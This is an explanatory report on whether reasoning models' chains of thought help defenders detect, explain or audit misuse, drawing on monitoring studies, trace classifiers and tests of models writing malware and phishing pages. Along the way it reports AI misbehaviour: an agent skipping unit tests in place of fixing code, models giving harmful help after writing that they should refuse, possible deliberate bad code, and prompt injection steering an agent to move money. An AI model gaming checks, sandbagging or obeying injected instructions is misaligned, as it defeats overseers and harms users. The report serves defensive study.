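# Does a reasoning model's chain of thought help defenders detect, explain or audit misuse?

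## What is a chain of thought, and what would a defender want from it?

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write such text before it answers a question or takes an action. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the most advanced models now work this way. The brief presents the practice as a partial remedy for the "black box" problem, which is that people can see what an AI system puts out but often cannot follow the process behind it. This would appeal to defenders, meaning the companies, investigators and outside checkers who try to stop people from using models to do harm. But most of the research concerns models that go wrong without anyone asking them to, and not all of it applies to misuse.

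### From prompt to answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text so far, including what it has already written. With a reasoning model, the text starts with the prompt, which holds the user's request and any instructions from the company running the product. The model then writes its chain of thought, followed by either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run something outside the model, such as a web search or a command on a computer. The tool's result joins the same text, and the model may write more reasoning before its next call. A model that works through a task with repeated tool calls is usually called an agent. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* puts the length of the reasoning at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

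Nearly all leading systems use a network design called the Transformer, which processes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that information from a late layer can return to an early one only by being written as text and fed back in. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, and any long enough series of steps that each depend on the last has to pass through it. This argument weakens as designs allow more latent reasoning, which is computation that never becomes text.

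Chain of thought began as a way of prompting models. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples before a question and found that large models then wrote out their own steps and got more answers right. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 without worked examples, but with them it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. To test whether the steps themselves mattered, the researchers had the model write a row of dots instead, or give the steps after the answer, and it did about as well as with no steps. They called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, but cautioned that fully describing the computation behind an answer remained an open question. Of 50 correct answers they checked by hand, two reached the right number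 by chance through faulty reasoning.

From late 2024, developers began training models to reason step by step before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model that had learned to use its chain of thought through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then described how to train such a model. The reward for the first model in the paper gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning between a pair of markers before the answer. Neither part scored the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's score on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer and switched between English and Chinese.

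Much of the safety interest in chains of thought comes from this way of training. Training rewards final answers for looking helpful and harmless. Korbak and colleagues argue that if no reward applies to the reasoning, it may contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intention to misbehave.

### Raw traces, summaries and transcripts

The raw trace is the chain of thought exactly as the model wrote it, and a summarised trace is a shorter, rewritten version. Users of commercial models rarely see the raw trace. With o1, OpenAI hid it and showed a summary written by a model, which has become common practice. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, states that customers never get the raw chain of thought, only a summary written by a different model, and that the newest models leave out even the summary unless the customer asks for it.

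The difference between a raw trace and a summary matters more for misuse than for most purposes. OpenAI also publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these expose the raw trace. Its guide for developers, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, warns that the trace may contain harmful content and recommends showing users a summary that a second model has filtered to remove such content. That is sensible for a chat window, but the filtering removes the material a defender would look for, so a harmless summary is poor evidence that the trace was harmless.

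A transcript is the full record of a run, including the prompts, chain of thought, tool calls, tool outputs, and answers. Much of it does not depend on the model's account of itself, such as the log of which commands ran.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

Misuse means a person using a model to do harm. For example, a man asks a coding model for a program that copies saved passwords from other people's computers, and the model follows his instructions and writes it.

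Misbehaviour is when a model acts against its instructions or its developer's intent without a person asking it to. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives a clear example. An agent had to repair some software until it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks. The agent wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to skip the tests, then added code to do that instead of repairing the software.

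Misuse and misalignment call for different defences. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, addresses misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. It addresses misaligned models (models whose aims differ from their developers') through better training, backed by containment. Progress on one problem can make the other harder. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises the concern that a system that reliably follows instructions is what makes misuse possible.

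Misuse differs from misbehaviour mainly in who the adversary is. In misbehaviour, the suspected adversary is the model that writes the trace, while in misuse it is the user who writes the prompt, and the model may have no reason to hide anything. If the man above has made his purpose plain, the trace will quite likely restate it. If he has called the program a backup tool and nothing gives him away, the trace will candidly describe a backup tool, which won't help a defender. Studies of whether models can disguise their reasoning are therefore only partly relevant to misuse, and they don't cover the problems that arise when a user deceives the model.

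Some cases, such as prompt injection, fall in between. An outsider plants instructions in a web page or document that an agent will later read, so there is a human attacker, but the user is the victim. Korbak and colleagues give an example of such a trace: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

### Detecting, explaining and auditing

A defender might want three separate things from a trace, and discussions of "monitoring" tend to run them together.

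Detecting means flagging a case in time to act on it, which current practice often fails to do. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, note that the usual monitor inspects a session only after it has run, when the harm may already have happened. Defenders who see a flag the next morning can still close the account, but they can't retrieve a program that the user has already copied.

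Explaining means saying how and why something happened, including which part of the request led to which step and how the model interpreted the task. This depends heavily on faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what caused the output, and there are good reasons to doubt how faithful chains of thought are.

Auditing means giving a third party a record it can check without taking the developer's word. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) observe that outsiders cannot reproduce a developer's published scores without the traces behind them, so auditing depends on who may read the raw traces.

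A trace that helps detect misuse may not help explain it, and an audit depends on what records are kept, as a harmless, invented example shows. A school runs a maths tutor built on a reasoning model, with a rule that it gives only hints for questions on the current worksheet. A pupil asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, a sum taken from Anthropic's documentation. The raw trace opens with "this is question 4 on this week's sheet", goes through 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21 and 147 = 7 × 21, and stops. The tutor then breaks the rule by answering 21. Software that checked only the answer would find ordinary arithmetic, but software that also had the trace could detect the violation and hold the answer back before it reached the pupil. The trace hardly helps explain the failure, because it contains nothing about why the tutor broke the rule. The rule may have dropped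 out of the prompt, or the model may have mistaken the pupil for a teacher. If the school has kept only a summary that reads "used Euclid's algorithm", an auditor has no evidence that the question was on the worksheet.

Research has concentrated on detection. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) names detecting dangerous actions as the ultimate goal of reading the chain of thought, and treats faithfulness as a separate property. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour from the information available to it. High monitorability helps with detection, but it does not show that the trace would explain the behaviour.

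### Monitors and their errors

A monitor is a person, model or classifier that examines a model's activity and flags what looks harmful. It is often a second language model with a short set of instructions. For example, OpenAI used its older GPT-4o to monitor a newer reasoning model. Action-only monitoring covers the tool calls and outputs but not the chain of thought, so it is the natural baseline for testing whether the chain of thought adds anything. Some monitors don't use text at all, such as activation probes, which are small classifiers that work from the model's internal numerical states.

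A monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Judging a monitor takes both, since one that flags everything has perfect recall but also flags every harmless case.

Misuse makes the second number especially painful, because harmful requests are rare among ordinary ones. Imagine a service with a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 9,999 innocent requests, so about one flag in 112 is real. Plain accuracy hides all this: a monitor that never flags anything would be right 99.99% of the time. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, drops accuracy for comparisons between models and multiplies two rates:

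g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

The silent monitor now scores 0 and the one in the example scores 0.891. This comparison is fairer, but the 0.891 doesn't show that 111 of every 112 flags are false alarms. To interpret monitoring results, a reader needs to know how common the harm was in the test and how common it is in real traffic.

The harm done by false alarms depends on what happens after the flag. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with a high false positive rate can still be useful where the model can easily try again. Retrying suits misbehaviour by the model, since a second attempt at an honest task may well raise no flag. It suits misuse by a user much less, because the suspect request is still in the prompt on the second attempt. Each flag then ends in a refusal or a human review, which most of the people affected would not deserve.

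### The hope and the caution of July 2025

The standard statement of the case for reading traces is a position paper by Korbak and colleagues. Its 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, and most work for competing employers. The paper's central claim is that systems that "think" in human language offer "a unique opportunity for AI safety", because a monitor can search their chains of thought for the intent to misbehave.

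The paper gives two reasons for expecting this to work. The first is necessity. On hard enough tasks, a Transformer has to use the chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand what it writes there. If the gravest harms need long planning, the planning should leave text behind. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. The paper considers propensity less robust, since a model might learn to override it, but says it can still expose misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed.

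They also warn that this kind of monitoring is "not a panacea", that traces are incomplete, and that a benign-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety where the model could have done the reasoning internally. They recommend monitoring "only as an addition to existing safety research directions and not as a replacement". They also call it fragile, because more reinforcement learning could push the text away from readable language and new designs could move the reasoning out of text altogether. Training that scores the chain of thought itself, for example by rewarding it for containing nothing offensive, could also make it a worse guide to how the model reaches its decisions.

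*DeepSeek-R1* already used that last kind of training in a later stage, when it applied its harmlessness reward to the whole response, including the reasoning. It also rewarded keeping to one language, which made the traces easier to follow but slightly reduced performance. Rewarding the text can evidently make it more readable, but a trace rewarded for looking harmless is less reliable evidence in a misuse case.

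Later work has somewhat weakened the necessity argument. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports such failures, although it tested only benign behaviours, on models of at most 31 billion parameters. Monitorability has also proved fragile. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure that its GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models and can complete far more tasks without a chain of thought.

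The necessity argument is weaker for misuse than it looks. Nearly all the paper's examples are of misbehaviour, and a human attacker appears mainly as one of two adversaries who might try to evade a monitor. A sophisticated cyberattack may well require long planning, but much of what a malicious user could ask for is smaller, and a capable model might write a short harmful program with little or no written reasoning. In those cases a defender relies on propensity, meaning the model's tendency to write down what it has been asked to do and why, even when it doesn't need to.

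## What does the trace show when a model writes harmful code?

When a model writes a harmful program, most of its trace is ordinary programming. The model interprets the request, plans the code, drafts it and makes corrections, much as it would for a calendar app. Only a few sentences may reveal a harmful purpose, so it helps to know where they tend to appear.

Two studies have labelled the parts of traces, though neither focuses on harmful code. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) split 104 traces of four open-weight models working on harmless Python tasks into 3,943 segments and sorted these into six behaviours. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,018 traces of responses to harmful requests, also from four open-weight models, that an earlier dataset had marked as harmful or partly harmful. Each of the 56,931 sentences received one of 16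 labels. People labelled 691 sentences, and a language model then labelled the full set. Cybersecurity and malware are only one of the ten kinds of harm covered, so many of the traces have nothing to do with code. In both studies the models were doing what someone had asked, so the results bear on misuse more directly than most research on traces does.

### The stages of a trace

Suppose the man who wanted a program to copy saved passwords from other people's computers now adds that he looks after those computers for his employer. Reduced to an outline, the trace might go like this:

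1. *Request.* The user wants a program that gathers saved passwords and sends them to him. He says he manages the computers.
2. *Permission.* This could be theft. But an administrator might need it, so carry on.
3. *Parts.* Find the passwords, copy them, send them, show nothing on the screen.
4. *Approach.* There are two ways to copy them. Use the one that security software is less likely to notice.
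5. *Draft.* A first version of the program.
6. *Errors.* Sending fails when a computer is offline. No fix found.

Real traces rarely move through the stages of reasoning in order. In Huang and colleagues' code-writing tasks, when models moved on from checking their work, they went back to planning 60% of the time.

A defender can read the user's claimed purpose in the restated request. In the outline, the restatement also links the user to a job, which an investigator could check with the employer. Restatements like this made up 17% of the code-writing segments that Huang and colleagues labelled.

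At the permission stage, a defender may be able to see where a model moved from refusing to complying. Kakkar and colleagues separately label sentences in which the model acknowledges it should refuse but continues anyway, recasts the task as acceptable, or gives the user a benign motive, as in step 2. A developer could use such sentences to learn which argument got past the model's training. But only 296 sentences in the whole collection override a refusal, and only 780 supply a benign motive. In 70% of the traces that reached harmful content, the five sentences before it contained neither caution nor an excuse for going ahead. The researchers checked only those five sentences, so a model that weighed the request at the start and then planned for more than five sentences would still count as having gone directly into harm.

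Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, describe three ways DeepSeek R1 failed when they tested it with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Sometimes its trace mentioned the danger, but R1 followed the request anyway. Sometimes the trace mentioned the danger but treated the disguised request as legitimate, and sometimes it never mentioned the danger. A developer would want to know which failure occurred, because a model that never considers safety needs different training from one that considers it and gets it wrong.

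Searching for warning words is a poor way to find these moments. Kakkar and colleagues point out that a model may remark that something is illegal just before refusing, or as a disclaimer on instructions it goes on to give. A reader can tell which only from the sentences that follow.

Before writing any code, the model splits the job into parts in its trace and names the functions it plans to build. Kakkar and colleagues found about eight sentences of this kind per trace. The model may later postpone some of these functions or fail to build them, and nobody could recover those from the finished program.

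The choice of approach is perhaps the most useful stage for judging purpose, because it can include reasons. A program that runs without showing anything on the screen might be a harmless background tool, but step 4 makes that less plausible. About 3.5% of the sentences in Kakkar and colleagues' collection deal with hiding the activity or avoiding blame for it, and another 4.3% deal with getting around an obstacle. Planning of all kinds made up 43% of the segments in the harmless code-writing traces.

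Drafts of the code often appear in the trace well before the answer. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B had to write a function that finds the two closest numbers in a list. It produced 7,430 tokens of reasoning for a 12-line solution of 103 tokens. It spent 1,175 tokens on understanding the task, 1,496 on selecting a method, 1,541 on drafting code and 2,923 on revising it. The complete function appeared in the trace 211 tokens before the reasoning ended.

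The passages where the model looks for errors in its code reveal gaps in its knowledge, which help a defender judge whether the program is likely to have worked. These gaps don't indicate the user's skill, since a skilled programmer may ask for something the model can't finish. Checking took up 34% of the code-writing segments. Huang and colleagues caution that text about checking a solution doesn't show that the model checked it internally.

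These percentages are rough. Huang and colleagues left out traces longer than 3,000 tokens, although Qwen3-32B's median trace length on one of their two code-writing benchmarks was 3,318. Their two annotators initially agreed on 69% of segments. The percentages also change with the task. When the models had to repair existing programs, 46% of segments dealt with finding the fault and only 5% with checking the repair. So if someone asked a model to fix malware he already had, the trace would contain a lot of diagnosis and perhaps very little about what the program is for.

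### Tenable's test of DeepSeek R1

In March 2025 the security company Tenable published *DeepSeek Deep Dive*, a test of DeepSeek R1 in which the raw trace was visible. It covered a keylogger, which records what someone types, and simple ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The test shows what a trace looked like at each stage, but two programs are too few to measure anything, and Tenable has a commercial interest in threats like these because it sells security products.

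R1 refused the first request for a keylogger. It wrote in its trace that such programs can do harm and that the user might be studying security, then concluded that it should decline and suggest legitimate ways to learn. The testers then got past the refusal, which they called trivial. The later traces went through most of the stages in the outline above. R1 wrote questions to itself about what a keylogger was and where to begin. It compared ways of recording keystrokes, noted that antivirus software might detect one of them, and wrote that it wasn't sure how to build another. It ended with a five-step plan whose last step was to look into hiding the program.

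The code fell short of the plan. Four errors stopped the keylogger from working, and R1 could not fix them when asked, so the testers corrected them by hand. The program then recorded keystrokes, but it had no code to hide it from the Windows list of running programs. In a second round, R1 produced a version that hid and encrypted its log file, and the testers had to repair one more critical error. All the ransomware samples needed editing by hand before they would compile, and the testers got only a few to run. R1's reasoning about the ransomware had included possible difficulties with file permissions and large files, and ended with a mention of legal and ethical problems.

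The trace showed that R1 had planned for the keylogger to hide itself, which a defender could not have learned from the code alone. But a defender who read only the trace might have assumed that the keylogger could do this, so the code was needed to see how far R1 got. Tenable concluded that R1 could produce the basic structure of malware and help a beginner learn the relevant concepts quickly.

### What later models can build

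Some later systems have produced working code for harmful purposes without human repair. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) asked models to copy a real website for spear-phishing, in which an attacker tricks a specific person into giving away passwords or other information. The models worked as agents inside a programming editor, where they could create files, run programs and read the errors. The study reports testing 40 models with five prompts each, producing 200 sets of website code. An attempt counted as a success if the code ran without errors and displayed a page, and the researchers did not correct code that was nearly right.

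Of the 37 models in their results table, nine, including GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on all five prompts, and 16 never succeeded. A page that loads may still be a bad copy, so the researchers also compared each page with the original pixel by pixel, on a scale where the closest copy in the study scored 100%. Of the 21 models that produced a working page, 17 scored 31% or less, and three GPT models scored above 90%.

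This is not a direct comparison with Tenable's test, because a web page is a different job from a keylogger, and probably an easier one. The tools also account for some of the difference, since GPT-4o, which is older than R1, succeeded on two of the five prompts. An agent that can run its code doesn't need a person to report what went wrong, so many of its errors will show up in the tool outputs. A defender who wants to know whether the program worked should check there.

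Two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3, concluded while reasoning that the request was dangerous and stopped before using any tools. (The paper's description of its methods states that no model refused, but its results contradict this.) Malloy and Tegawende suggest that some models may have recognised the danger and deliberately written bad code. They published the reasoning logs, which might help test that idea, but left most of the analysis for later, so the study provides much more evidence about what agents can build than about what their traces contain.

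### Harmful reasoning behind a safe answer

A model can also write harmful material in its trace and then refuse to answer. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened in seven models of the DeepSeek R1 family. The harmful prompts came from StrongReject, a set of requests that violate usage policies, and WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged each trace and each answer separately.

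| Trace and answer | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Unsafe trace, safe answer | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Safe trace, unsafe answer | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Both unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

On StrongReject, about 35% of the safe answers came after an unsafe trace, compared with 14% on WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak figure may be lower because a disguised request that gets harmful material into the trace usually gets it into the answer too. Also on WildJailbreak, 15% of the unsafe answers followed a trace that the classifier judged safe, which should concern anyone who plans to read only traces.

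The exact figures depend on the classifier. Llama Guard agreed with human judgements on 88% of the 272 responses that Jiang and colleagues used to check it. But *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 safety classifiers and found that traces are hard to judge. None of the five Llama Guard versions it tested had an F1 score above 64% on traces. F1 falls when a classifier misses unsafe text or flags safe text. A classifier may mark a trace as unsafe merely because it discusses a dangerous subject, or miss a few harmful sentences among many harmless ones.

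Zhou and colleagues got a similar result with a different judge, GPT-4o, and included tests closer to harmful code. The table gives the share of R1's answers and traces that GPT-4o judged safe.

| Test | Safe answers | Safe traces |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 49.6% | 38.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 33.2% | 18.9% |

The difference between the columns is the minimum share of responses with an unsafe trace but a safe answer. It is 10.7% for the code-running tests and 2.6% for the cyberattack requests. The lower figure is hardly reassuring, because R1 rarely refused the cyberattack requests and gave unsafe answers to nearly all of them.

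Traces classed as "unsafe" can differ considerably. Zhou and colleagues found some in which R1 described ways to break into a network before refusing. In others, it identified the problem early and looked for a safer way to help, mentioning some related general information. The researchers consider the late refusals more serious because the trace already contains harmful material by then.

R1 dates from January 2025, and newer evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues collected 5,000 combinations of prompt, trace and answer and found that 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers were unsafe. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, along with versions of both edited to suppress refusals. A model that never refuses will tend to be unsafe in both places, which could explain why the two totals are so close. The totals don't show how often the unedited models refused after an unsafe trace.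 *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that most of the frontier models it tested rarely wrote harmful reasoning. The 2025 figures are therefore best read as describing R1 and its relatives, although criminals can still download and use those models.

That 2026 study treats the scarcity of harmful reasoning partly as a weakness. It argues that a model might handle ambiguous requests better if it could explore an unsafe possibility and then recover to give a safe and helpful answer. If developers train models to do that, more traces will contain harmful material behind a safe answer, and defenders will find it harder to tell whether a trace reflects attempted misuse or careful thinking about an innocent question.

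### Evidence and hazard

When a model starts working on harmful code in its trace and then refuses, the trace is evidence that someone asked for something harmful and that the model did part of the work. It may be the only evidence of how far the model got, because the answer contains just an apology. The trace is also a hazard, because anyone who can read it can get the material that the model left out of the answer.

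Huang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, from harmless code, of how much a reader could get from a trace. They gave Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off, the original task and a stored trace, and asked it to write the program. On the two code-writing benchmarks, the new programs were correct about as often as the originals, within 0.6 percentage points. Keeping only the first half of each trace caused no statistically significant loss. However, Qwen3-32B solved 71% of one benchmark and 68% of the other without any reasoning, so most of this success was possible without the trace and doesn't show that a trace is as good as the program. The traces probably did help on the harder task of repairing real software, where the model solved 3.5% of cases without reasoning and 7.7% when given its own earlier traces, although both figures rest on few successes.

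The clearer danger is that a trace may contain a full draft of the harmful code, as it did in the 12-line example. Cutting off the end of the trace would not reliably remove the draft, which may appear well before the reasoning finishes. Filtering out the harmful parts would remove the evidence, as summarizing the trace does. A company that keeps raw traces for investigations therefore has to protect them much as a security laboratory protects malware samples.

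Researchers face the same problem when they publish. Malloy and Tegawende withheld some details of how they got models to comply, but released the website code and the reasoning logs so others could build defences from them. Tenable published excerpts from the traces and code that its testers had repaired.

### What the trace leaves out

As with the supposed backup tool, a trace doesn't show whether the purpose a user claims is true. In Malloy and Tegawende's study, the prompts gave a false, harmless-sounding reason for copying the website, and nearly all the models accepted it. Sometimes the model makes up an innocent motive itself, so an investigator who reads in a trace that the user is probably a student should check whether the user said so.

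A trace can also mislead defenders by making legitimate users look like criminals. In the Tenable test, R1's traces contain plans for secretly recording what people type and avoiding antivirus software, but the people asking were security researchers.

A trace also leaves out work done elsewhere. Tenable's testers asked for the keylogger first and for ways to hide its log file later. If they had made the second request in a new session or to another company's model, neither trace would have covered the whole project. A request to make a file less visible could look innocent on its own. If a person does the planning and asks the model only for separate parts, the trace won't show the planning.

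The trace also doesn't show what happened to the code afterwards. Tenable's keylogger worked only after repairs made outside the model, so someone who had only R1's output would have found a program that didn't run. A reader could also overestimate the threat, because working code may never leave the computer it was tested on. Malloy and Tegawende opened their phishing pages only on a local machine, and a reader couldn't tell from the trace alone whether an attacker had later put pages like these online.

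Even the account of the code itself may be incomplete, because a model could plant a vulnerability without mentioning it in the trace.

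## Does reading the trace catch misuse that prompts and outputs miss?

A company that serves a model to the public can already check users' prompts and the model's outputs. Reading the trace as well is worthwhile only if it catches misuse that those checks miss, or clears innocent users they have flagged. Software can now recognise harmful material in traces fairly well. It is much less certain whether this stops more misuse, partly because many of the tests use plainly harmful prompts.

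### What a provider can inspect

Before a session starts, the provider has the account's history, including earlier requests and any past violations, and it then receives the prompt. While the model works, the provider can read the trace as it grows and measure the activations, which are the network's internal numerical states. The output comes last, though an agent's tool calls appear throughout the run. The provider can monitor only models on its own servers, so it sees none of this when a criminal runs an open-weight model at home.

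The trace could give an earlier warning than the output. Qwen3-32B generated 7,430 tokens of reasoning before its 12-line program, which would leave a monitor plenty of time to step in. The trace may also show how the model interpreted an ambiguous request. If the man who wants other people's saved passwords asks only for a copy of their browser settings, the trace might include a remark that the copy would contain passwords. When a model divides a job into functions that each look harmless, the plan connecting them may appear only in the trace.

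### Predicting the answer before the model gives it

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether the trace could give early warning of an unsafe response. They gave harmful prompts to open-weight reasoning models and had monitors predict from the trace whether the final response would be safe (a refusal) or unsafe. They took 313 prompts from StrongReject, 450 from SORRY-Bench and 200 from HarmBench, all public collections, and used each collection's automatic judge to decide whether the response was harmful.

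The five models belonged to the s1.1 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, whose developers trained existing models on worked reasoning without further safety training. In the main test, roughly three-quarters of the responses were unsafe. To create examples, the researchers cut each trace after every sentence and had the model answer from each partial trace, so one prompt produced many pairs of partial traces and responses.

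Most of the monitors read the text. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini were given instructions and, in some tests, labelled examples. ModernBERT, a small language model, was trained on the task. The researchers also ran the collections' own judges on the traces and counted a trace judged harmful as a prediction that the response would be harmful. Seven computer science graduate students also made predictions.

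The activation probe used the model's internal state at the end of a sentence, not the text. It reduced that state to 50 numbers and used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to classify the responses as safe or unsafe.

The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here "positive" means safe, so the figures measure how well a monitor predicted refusals, not how well it detected harm. The table covers the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model with 500-token traces.

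| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| The collection's own judge, run on the trace | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Activation probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The students worked on a smaller test of 60 traces. Some of them first studied 100 labelled examples and did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they relied on irrelevant features such as the length of the trace. One student said that studying the examples fully would have taken 20 hours. A probe trained on the same 100 examples beat both the students and GPT-4.1.

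On StrongReject, the probe also had the highest F1 for the other four models, between 54.8 and 75.1. But on both DeepSeek models, a judge that checked the trace paragraph by paragraph beat the probe on precision-recall AUC, which scores a monitor across all possible cut-offs instead of just one. The judge scored 53.2 to the probe's 52.7 on one model, and 61.1 to 54.2 on the other.

Chan and colleagues tested how early the probe could predict the outcome by varying how much of the trace it saw. Its F1 rose almost in a straight line, from about 50 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it, and they considered predictions reliable from about halfway. Predicting far ahead was harder. When the response was still 50 sentences away, probes trained for this task scored between 50 and 60 after 30 or 40 sentences of the trace, and 35 to 40 after five or fewer. Probes trained only on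 complete traces did better, which suggests that whether the model will comply is often determined early.

The probe's starting score of 50 presumably came from the prompt alone, so the reasoning added 25 to 30 points. This is encouraging for monitoring a model while it reasons, but the probe read activations, and the monitors that read the text did much worse.

The study also leaves out the hardest part of catching misuse, which is avoiding false positives on ordinary users, because all its prompts were harmful. The labels came from judging the response, so running the same judge on the output would have matched them every time. The probe's advantage is speed, but in a chat, a provider could get much the same protection by holding the finished answer until a classifier has checked it. An early warning matters more with agents, which can do damage before the run ends.

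### Traces that contradict the answer

Text monitors often failed because the response contradicted the trace. In one example, an s1.1 model weighed both sides, wrote that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, and then gave harmful instructions. Harmful reasoning was also sometimes followed by a refusal.

Caution that doesn't change what the model does is sometimes called performative. Kakkar and colleagues use "performative safety" for a disclaimer or warning in a trace that still provides harmful content. Chan and colleagues make a stronger claim by describing contradictory traces as unfaithful. A model could instead be undecided until it starts its answer. The reasoning in the main comparison also stopped at 500 tokens, so some traces may have ended before the model reached a decision. However, the text classifiers did slightly worse when the traces were longer, which is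 evidence against early cutoffs as the explanation.

Whatever the cause, a defender shouldn't treat concern in the model's trace as a reason to let a session through. A harmful trace also doesn't prove that the user received anything harmful.

### Classifiers built for traces

Most moderation tools are trained on prompts and answers, and they do worse on traces. In *ReasoningShield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six such tools on 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial models. On Grok-3's output, for example, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 44.7 for answers and 29.3 for traces. The tools often misjudged traces that ended with a safe conclusion.

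They then trained two small classifiers, with one billion and three billion parameters, on 7,000 traces from open-weight models. Their test set contained 2,200 human-labelled traces from eight models. A trace was labelled "harmful" if it contained details someone could act on, "potentially harmful" if it gave only partial or conceptual information about a harmful method, and safe otherwise. The F1 scores below count both harmful levels as unsafe.

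| Monitor | Traces from open-weight models | Traces from commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.2 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o with Llama Guard's instructions | 76.0 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o with ReasoningShield's instructions | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with ReasoningShield's instructions | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| ReasoningShield, three billion parameters | 91.8 | 81.4 |

ReasoningShield's advertised lead of about 16 points over GPT-4o on the open-weight traces falls by 12 points when GPT-4o gets the better instructions. On traces from commercial models, which were not in the training data, Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better than ReasoningShield. The main advantages of the small classifiers are speed and low memory use. The smallest ran ten times as fast as Qwen2.5-72B and needed about 2 GB of memory instead of 135 GB.

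A broader 2026 comparison by Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in newer tools. The 18 safety classifiers they tested had an average F1 of 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on answers and 66.3 on traces. YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored highest on traces, at 84.3, but missed 13.7% of the unsafe traces and flagged 15.8% of the safe ones. When attackers had encoded their prompts, its F1 on traces fell to 38.9, and it did no better on the answers.

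A reviewer who gets a flag also needs to know which passage caused it. Wu and colleagues compared the words that three of the classifier families cited as evidence with the words their annotators had marked. The best overlap score on traces was 14.9%. Li and colleagues got a better result with a looser test: human reviewers confirmed that ReasoningShield had identified relevant evidence in 89% of 120 risky traces.

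These scores measure how well a classifier recognises a harmful trace, but not how much it adds to checking outputs alone. To measure that, a provider would have to count how many harmful sessions and how many innocent ones only the trace check flagged.

In SafeChain, 22.4% of StrongReject responses paired an unsafe trace with a safe answer. An output check would have passed these responses, so the figure gives a rough idea of how often reading the trace would catch what an output check misses. But the answers were harmless, and StrongReject's prompts are so openly harmful that a prompt check should catch most of the attempts. The trace would be more valuable if the prompt looked innocent and the output was hard to judge, and these collections contain few cases like that.

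### Monitors that reason

People use "chain-of-thought monitoring" to mean reading another model's reasoning. This is easily confused with a monitor writing its own reasoning before giving a verdict, but a monitor can do either without the other. ReasoningShield does both, reading a trace and writing a step-by-step analysis of it.

Whether a monitor benefits from its own reasoning is a separate question from whether it should read the user-facing model's trace, and the evidence that it benefits is weak. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) examines classifiers that reason before judging prompts and responses. When the researchers had a classifier write its reasoning again, its verdict almost never changed. Adding reasoning did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, and a small classifier that gave its verdict directly performed about as well as a far larger one that reasoned.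 The researchers acknowledge that existing tests may be too easy for reasoning to help.

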